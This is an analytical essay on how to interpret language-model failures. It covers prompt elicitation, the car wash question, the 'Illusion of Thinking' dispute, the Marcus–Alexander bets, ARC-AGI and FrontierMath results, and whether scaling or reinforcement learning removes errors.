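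The models that failed may still have had the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tried several prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 20 times each. The model never answered the bare question correctly. Adding details about the user's car and where it was parked raised the success rate to 30 per cent. Telling the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result before answering raised it to 85 per cent, although this instruction contained no facts about cars. Combining all the additions raised it to 100 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 therefore had the knowledge but rarely used it unless the prompt made it state the goal first.

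*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same instruction worked in all 100 trials on the newer Sonnet 4.6. When the instruction was part of a long prompt like those commercial products use, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one prompt and six of 20 with another. A product can therefore fail on a question that its underlying model answers correctly every time under other conditions.

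Newer models still fail on similar questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 everyday scenarios with an unstated requirement, had people check them, and tested ten models as they stood in July 2026. When the requirement was that an object be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in only 47 per cent of samples. In one scenario, the choice was whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car. The correct answer was to drive, and the ten models gave it 46 per cent of the time on average.

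*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,145 requests that can't work as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 in 45.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed them, so these rates do not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Both sets of tests predate GPT-6 Astra.

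### Elicitation

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts to bring out a capability. The best result so far is only a lower bound on that capability, because another method might do better. For example, GPT-3 scored 28 per cent on sorting with the plain English prompt but 76 per cent with another, so a test using only the first would have underestimated it. nostalgebraist still thought the unreliability was informative, because GPT-3 got English syntax right in almost any context, and he took that kind of stability as a sign that the model had really learned a rule.

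A poorly chosen prompt can make larger models look worse than smaller ones. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests and found 115 on which the small models did better. He then gave those problems to three small and four large models. With ordinary prompts, the small models averaged 84.4 per cent and the large ones 40.2 per cent. When he asked for short answers, the large models gained 26.3 percentage points and the small ones lost 3.1. The large models moved ahead on two of the tests, those covering school mathematics and science. Hakim concludes that the large models already had the ability and that their long answers introduced errors.

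The experiment supports only the weaker conclusion that a ranking of models can depend on the prompt. Hakim had picked the 115 problems because the large models did badly on them, so almost any change of prompt would probably have narrowed the gap. The two reversals also rest on at most 24 problems. A fairer comparison would require short answers on all 1,485 problems. On reading comprehension, requiring them slightly widened the small models' lead.

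A prompt can also raise a score without bringing out the ability being tested. Wu and colleagues retested cases where a model had detected the trap but still complied with the request. Four models corrected more than 90 per cent of these answers when they were told about the trap or asked about the fact without the surrounding task. But pointing out the trap reveals much of the answer, and the retest excluded cases where the model hadn't detected the trap. Wu and colleagues also found that a general instruction to check whether a request is feasible raised scores on the whole test. But every question in that test contains a trap, so an instruction that made a model more likely to question any request, feasible or not, would also raise its score.

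Li, Zhang and colleagues designed their scenarios to detect this problem. They paired each scenario with a slightly edited version that lacks the hidden requirement. For example, someone who needs to move a couch should take the car, but someone moving a lamp can walk. A model that always recommends the more cautious option gets the first right and the second wrong. On an earlier test without such closely matched pairs, GPT-5.4 got 65.8 per cent of questions right in all ten attempts, and 74.8 per cent when told to list the necessary conditions first. On the matched pairs, the same instruction barely changed its answers where the requirement applied, and made it wrongly cautious about 5 percentage points more often where the requirement didn't apply.

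### How strong is the evidence from one error?

The strength of an error as evidence depends on how often the model would err in each case, with and without the ability. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

likelihood ratio = P(error, if the model lacks the ability) / P(error, if the model has it)

The odds that the model lacks the ability, after seeing the error, are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose a model without the ability errs 95 per cent of the time, and a model that has it but gets a poor prompt errs 30 per cent of the time. The ratio is 95/30, or about 3. If better elicitation lowers the second error rate to 2 per cent, the ratio rises to about 48. The table starts from even odds and also gives the corresponding ratio for a correct answer, which is evidence that the model has the ability.

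| Elicitation | Error rate without the ability | Error rate with it | Ratio for an error | Probability that the ability is missing, after one error | Ratio for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 76% | 14 |
| Good | 95% | 2% | 47.5 | 98% | 19.6 |

With poor elicitation, an error is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, while a correct answer is much stronger evidence that it has it. Good elicitation makes errors more informative. The calculation assumes that the better prompt doesn't help a model without the ability. If the prompt gives away the answer, the 95 per cent falls and so does the ratio.

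Ten errors in a row on the same question are usually weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than ten independent errors would be, because every attempt uses the same model and the same prompt. Ten independent errors would each multiply the odds by 3.2, or by about 100,000 in total. But suppose a model with the ability always fails on 30 per cent of possible prompts and never on the rest, while a model without it always fails on 95 per cent and never on the rest. Then ten errors on one prompt are no more informative than one, and together they multiply the odds by only about 3.

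The car wash results are close to this extreme. In Opper's test, 38 of the 53 models gave either ten right answers or ten wrong ones. In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on the bare question all 20 times. Treating those failures as independent would have multiplied the odds against the ability by about ten billion, yet with a different prompt the model answered correctly 17 times out of 20. Repeating one prompt only measures the effect of random sampling, so testing for other causes of error requires varying the wording, examples and format.

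Errors by different models aren't independent, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Wu and colleagues found that the weaker models with publicly available parameters tended to fail on the same questions.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 a group of Apple researchers started a widely followed argument about what errors show. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, whose post-training has taught them to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

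- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a single row have to change places.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
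- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues tested ordinary and reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size and a program checking every move. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which reasoning models failed, those models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

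Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), crediting the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so the models had scored zero for not solving unsolvable puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also argued that long solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, but the Apple tests allowed 64,000. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he admitted that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

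Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and their main result held. Models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and a solution for eight takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted in a revised version that the failures came well before the limits, and suggested that models cut their answers short because they misjudge how much they can write. This could explain why a list of moves ends early, but not why the first wrong move with eight disks came at around move 40 of 255. The impossible River Crossing puzzles also don't explain the failures with three pairs.

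Small errors accumulating over a long task, as janus argued about GPT-3, could explain some of the apparent collapse. DeepSeek-R1, one of the reasoning models, solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2 per cent of attempts. If its chance of error was the same at every move, it got each move right about 99.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, it would solve the seven-disk puzzle in 43 per cent of attempts, the nine-disk puzzle in 3 per cent and the ten-disk puzzle in 0.1 per cent.

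This can't be the full explanation, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy per move seems to depend on the size of the puzzle. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Random sampling isn't the main cause either, because DeepSeek-R1 still failed at eight disks when the software always chose the most probable token.

The two sides also disagreed about which ability the puzzle tested. Lawsen counted a correct program as evidence that a model can reason about the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues replied that such programs are probably in the training data, and compared letting a model use tools to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. A correct program shows that a model can state the method, and a correct list of moves shows that it can carry out the method over many steps. The models were much better at stating the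 method than at carrying it out.

None of this shows that larger successors will have the same limits. The Apple experiments tested only one generation of models, so they offer little evidence of "fundamental barriers". They also found that reasoning models could solve larger puzzles than ordinary versions of the same models before failing, so post-training changed the point of failure.

### When success misleads

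Some researchers argue that failures teach more than successes. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) argue that a success proves little when a model can pass the test by a shortcut. They reject the common view that a success proves some network can do the task, whereas a failure may come only from the technology's current imperfections. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi, who had claimed that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, endorsed that view.

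A popular test of whether models follow rules of grammar includes questions on subject–verb agreement. These should require a grasp of sentence structure, but a model could answer all of them by making the verb agree with the first noun. In another test, models answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. They scored 65.7 per cent when they saw the picture, the question and the answer options, and 52.9 per cent when they saw only the options. Guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

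Kodner and colleagues also argue that two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a digital clock and an analogue clock can show the same time. Behaving as people do therefore can't establish that a network works like a human mind, but failing to do so counts against that particular network. They accept that one failure doesn't rule out neural networks as a class.

This second argument is sound, but it concerns whether models explain human language. A model can have an ability without exercising it in a human way. The argument about shortcuts is still relevant to what a model can do. Suppose a model without the ability can use a shortcut to succeed 60 per cent of the time, while a model with the ability succeeds 98 per cent of the time. A correct answer then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.6 in favour of the ability, while an error gives a ratio of 20 against it. Whether errors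 or correct answers are more informative depends on which occur more easily for reasons unrelated to the ability.

Test questions that appeared in the training data create the same problem. Shojaee and colleagues noted that models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although people found the 2025 edition easier. The models may have seen the older problems or their solutions during training. A model can also find discussions of a famous question through web search. On one page from Opper, the model Sonar Pro correctly recommends taking the car and cites accounts of the "AI car wash test".

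Even without a leak, a model can answer the car wash question correctly for a bad reason. Mynavi News' *「50ｍ先の洗車場、歩くべきか、運転すべきか」* (2026) reports that two models recommended driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them harms the environment. Li, Zhang and colleagues found a less obvious case in GPT-OSS-120B, which answered "drive" to all six wordings of the question. They varied the distance and compared the model's preferences with its preferences for a trip to a coffee shop. It only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away, so the need to bring the car was enough to change its answer to driving. But on the car wash question, its preference still shifted towards driving as the distance grew, which shouldn't happen if the need for the car determined the answer.

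### Uneven abilities

People often generalise from one error to other tasks. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* describes sceptics who took the car wash answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent. That inference would be reasonable about a person, because human abilities tend to develop in a familiar order. An adult who can't work out how to get a car washed will almost certainly fail at research mathematics.

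Language models acquire abilities in a different order from people. janus observed that people learn early that objects still exist when out of sight, whereas models learned to imitate famous authors before they could keep track of objects in a story. Their abilities are therefore uneven by human standards. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 63.1 per cent of the traps in which someone offers a lookalike for something official, such as a photograph of banknotes as payment, but only 30.3 per cent of those involving an unsuitable tool. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles than on short River Crossing ones because the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing. If so, how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model.

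In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed participants whether a respondent had answered one question correctly and asked how the same respondent would do on another. From about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks, they found that people generalise in consistent, predictable ways, but that language models' results often didn't follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people who had seen these models answer other questions correctly trusted them with questions the models couldn't answer.

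## Which failures went away, and was it scale that removed them?

We can't tell from the errors of one generation of models whether later models will repeat them. But critics have published dated lists of failures since 2020, and newer models have now answered the same questions.

### Marcus, Davis and Alexander

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Given two trophies on a table and then one more, it gave the total as five. It continued "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that a machine that could predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that understanding a passage means working out what has happened in it, and that people easily understand words they didn't predict.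 He treated GPT-2 as a test of whether learning from data alone can produce intelligence. He thought that approach had failed so far and advised investing in different ones.

GPT-3 followed within months, with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested it and reported their results in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). When a thirsty person in one story added a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drank it, GPT-3 continued with "You are now dead." In another story, it had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. GPT-3 got the juice question right when a longer prompt offered "dangerous" and "safe" as options. Marcus and Davis gave this little weight, because a user can't know in advance which wording will work.

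In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave the old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly he marked. He gave it four and a half out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried a similar question each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published examples. Alexander accepted that language models might still lack some essential part of intelligence, but he argued that these examples didn't show it, since each kind of mistake kept disappearing within a year or two.

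In the full title of his post, he credits the models' size, but the second comparison doesn't support that. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus identifies the newer model as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT gives the largest version 175 billion parameters, the same as GPT-3, so the gain over the original GPT-3 probably came from post-training.

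Marcus granted that a given prompt was now more likely to get a right answer than it had been with GPT-2, but he denied that the models had gained any real model of the world. Davis pointed out that Alexander had retested only failures, so he couldn't have noticed questions that the older model got right and the newer one got wrong. On the full set of GPT-3 questions, Davis found a smaller gain, and some answers were worse than before.

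Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected the same. He disputed only the idea that the improvements would stop before human level. He put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 per cent right, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3, and he didn't think the child's errors showed the lack of a model of the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each larger model would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and argued that even if it did, this wouldn't show that it was approaching AGI.

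### The image bet

The exchange had begun with pictures. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator of 2022, often drew the right objects in the wrong relation to one another, for example by putting lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. Combining parts in the way a description requires is called compositionality. Alexander expected these problems to go away within months. A reader called Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them would be as hard as building human-level AI. They bet $100 on five prompts, each of which named a style and a scene:

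1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, where the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat
3. Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox, and the fox wears lipstick
5. Pixel art: a farmer holds a red basketball inside a cathedral

On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern Branwen, who wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis*, would settle any dispute. Robots could replace people in the pictures, because some models would not draw humans.

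Three months later, Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen had met the cat, llama and basketball prompts. The data-labelling company Surge AI then asked ten of its workers to judge the pictures, and only the cat clearly passed. The workers split evenly over whether the best llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait for the full three years.

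| Date | Model | Prompts met | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, reduced to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander, with Branwen's agreement |

The bet allowed ten pictures per prompt, which made it easier to win than it looks. A model that draws each prompt correctly one time in ten has a 65 per cent chance of at least one correct picture in ten, and a 77 per cent chance of getting at least three of the five prompts right. But *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that ChatGPT 4o got all five right on the first try, which such a model would do once in 100,000 trials.

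In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that the bet was won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they might have entered the training data, and developers can prepare extra data for any known problem. He asked the same model to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

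Memorizing the five prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus himself found that 4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the bet's prompts. Alexander found it still made mistakes on a longer prompt about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. By mid-2025 the model could combine a few parts correctly but failed on prompts with more parts or stranger ones. This performance is enough to refute the view that the original five prompts required human-level AI.

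Larger models were only part of the change. Alexander had expected DALL-E 3 to be much bigger but otherwise basically the same. OpenAI's *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (2023) attributes much of DALL-E 3's progress to training on long, detailed captions written by another model. ChatGPT 4o used a new design in which the language model itself generated the picture.

### ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

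Google engineer François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. According to ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the version tested on some of the public puzzles.

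A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025, when the best reasoning models scored a few per cent on it. By July 2026 both sets were nearly solved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first set and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced grids with small games that come without instructions. People had solved all 135 of them, but when the test came out in March 2026 the best leading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, lists the next scores as 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent in September.

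These figures are not the share of games solved. For each completed level, the launch rules set the score at

score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the human reference player therefore scores 1 per cent on a level it has completed. Halving the number of actions quadruples the score, so a moderate gain in efficiency can look like a leap.

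The set-up also makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent with a different harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard harness, the model has to decide which notes to carry forward. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in that harness, far above its best result in the standard one.

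OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. In the standard harness, Sol lost its reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but the two scores come from different set-ups, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

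Chollet objects to software that contains knowledge of the test, but in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* he accepts general settings that every customer can use. Test-specific software is a real problem, since a harness built for one known game took Claude Opus 4.6 to 97.1 per cent on that game, while the model scored 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's features aren't specific to these games. So 99.9 per cent better measures what Astra can do under good conditions, while 62.7 per cent is fairer to compare with earlier models' scores.

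Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. When the research institute Epoch AI released Tier 4, the hardest tier, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Errors in the test may have caused some of the early failures, because Epoch's corrections in June 2026 affected 42 per cent of the problems across all tiers.

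### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Some failures got worse with scale, a pattern called inverse scaling. In 2022 researchers offered prizes for tasks that show it, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winners. In one task, the model must end a well-known saying with a different word. Larger models have learned the saying better, so they are more likely to give the usual ending. In another task, the model must say whether a bet was a good decision. The worked examples in the prompt are all good bets that won or bad bets that lost, but the bet in the question is a good one that lost or a bad one that won. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome.

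*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the same eleven tasks on a model with 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. The likely reason is that each task contains an easier, misleading task. Small models can do neither, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the misleading task, and the largest do the intended one. GPT-4 later answered all the betting questions correctly.

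Size helped less on questions that invite popular myths. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) found in *TruthfulQA* that the largest models were generally the least truthful. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after post-training. These results fit the view that pretraining rewards a model for repeating common errors.

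### Failures that remain

Language models still invent facts. In November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best result on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gives its score as 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and questions it declines count as zero. A model could therefore score 54 by getting 77 per cent right and 23 per cent wrong, or by getting 60 per cent right and 6 per cent wrong and declining the rest. The second model would be much safer to rely on. The problem seems to be shrinking, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of that model's overall gain to fewer invented facts.

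Reliability also remains uneven and can get worse between versions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed substantial improvements in understanding what users intend. Two months later, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model's successor solved extremely hard problems but often misjudged what the user wanted, a fault he had thought was gone. He relied largely on users' impressions. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a more systematic test with 206 tasks from eleven fields, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

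The evidence on unfamiliar situations is mixed. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, because the game used common mechanics, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC Prize says that even Astra's results don't show that Astra is an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

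The table is current as of the end of November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes models released by then, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, but the ARC-AGI scores are for earlier models.

| Claimed failure | Date of claim | Status | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 can't add up objects or link places to languages (Marcus) | January 2020 | Most published examples gone by 2022 | Over 100 times the parameters, then post-training |
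| GPT-3 can't reason about everyday situations (Marcus and Davis) | August 2020 | Most retested examples gone by 2022, but the car wash question and its relatives still cause errors | Post-training, later written reasoning |
| Image models can't combine parts as described (Vitor) | June 2022 | Bet prompts solved by June 2025, but harder prompts still failed then | Better captions and a new design |
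| Larger models do worse on eleven tasks | 2022 | Seven no longer got steadily worse | A larger model |
| Models can't solve ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2019 | 97.5% in July 2026 | Mainly reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning |
| Models can't solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | March 2025 | 90.4% in July 2026 | Newer reasoning models |
| Models can't learn unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | March 2026 | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the set-up | Newer models and better memory between moves |
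| Models can't solve FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | Newer models and a corrected test |
| Models state falsehoods as facts (Marcus and Davis) | August 2020 | Less common, but not solved | Post-training, among other changes |
| Models are unreliable from one task to the next (Marcus and Davis) | August 2020 | Persists | Better average scores, with some setbacks |

### Selection

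A list like this depends on who chose the cases. The two testers explained in notes to the GPT-3 tests that they had designed hard prompts, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered sensibly. They did not record how many they dropped, so the published failures are weak evidence of how often GPT-3 failed in general.

Retesting only the failures biases the result the other way. Suppose a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, and a critic asks each once and publishes the 50 failures. If someone later asks the same model those 50 questions again, it will get about 25 right without having improved. Some of the progress in Alexander's retest may be due to this effect. Asking all 100 questions again would avoid the bias and also reveal any that a newer model had begun to get wrong.

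Test designers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so scores on new tests start low and have little room to fall. These tests also tend to have answers that a program can check, which makes similar tasks easy to use in reinforcement learning. Benchmark results therefore probably overstate how readily failures disappear in work that is hard to score, such as judging what a user wants. Collections of trick questions have the opposite bias, because their writers can keep revising the questions until a strong model fails.

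### Size or training method?

The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is the best evidence that scale itself removes failures, because OpenAI kept nearly the same design and training method. Later improvements are harder to attribute to scale. On ARC-AGI-1, four years of mostly larger models and more data raised the score from 0 to 5 per cent, and o3 then raised it by another 70 points. ARC Prize concluded at the time that giving GPT-4 more computation could not have produced this result.

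Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance without making the model larger. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that a pretrained model solved 15.6 per cent of problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition at the first attempt, and 71 per cent after reinforcement learning alone.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows that a more capable model doesn't always need more computation, though this relies on an estimate because OpenAI doesn't publish its figures. Epoch thinks extra post-training had become a better use of computation than a larger pretraining run, and that OpenAI could do it more quickly on a smaller model. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more computation again, so it did not take GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had ended.

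### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning could remove a failure by teaching the model something new, or by making a correct answer it already produced occasionally into its usual one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

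pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The image bet used the same idea with k = 10. In an invented example, a pretrained model solves each of ten problems in 10 per cent of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 80 per cent and the pretrained model is expected to score 10. More attempts don't change the trained model's score, but the pretrained model's expected score passes 80 per cent at 16 attempts and keeps rising towards 100.

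Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The pretrained models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had reduced the range of problems they could solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions did expand that range.

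But a right answer can be a lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to the hardest problems and found sound reasoning for most of those problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model kept its lead on recent AIME problems even at 1,024 attempts. This result depends on the judging model, which can also make mistakes.

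Longer and more varied training may also produce different results. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved, however many times it tried. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

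*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, at least when the training tasks require it. The researchers first taught a model a set of invented operations on text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model went on to solve problems that combined more than two, whereas a model that had practised only single operations did not.

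These experiments used small models and much less reinforcement learning than the leading developers now use, so they can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's ability was already present after pretraining. For someone who asks a question once, the failure is gone whether the ability came from pretraining or reinforcement learning. The source of the ability matters more to a developer with an automatic checker, who can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works.

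### Why both camps can claim vindication

In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale alone would transform what the systems can do, and said that models generalise far worse than people. For people who had called scaling insufficient, this was a notable concession, since Marcus had criticised Sutskever's views on prediction in 2020. These critics can also cite InstructGPT, the slow progress on ARC-AGI-1 before o3, and GPT-5.

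People who had expected the failures to disappear can reply that most of the published failures have disappeared. The systems that no longer make these errors still started from large pretrained networks, and developers improved them partly by putting more computation into reinforcement learning. This supports the broad claim that scaling can give systems built on a text predictor the missing abilities. The sceptics' evidence counts mainly against the narrow claim that pretraining alone is enough.

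Alexander had treated these claims separately in 2022. He gave a 90 per cent probability that the first AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, 66 per cent that it would also do without the hand-built symbolic systems that Marcus favours, and only 40 per cent that it would need no further paradigm shift. Marcus had accepted that newer models would correct particular mistakes. He later objected, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, that Alexander had portrayed him as claiming to have proved that purely statistical AI was a dead end.

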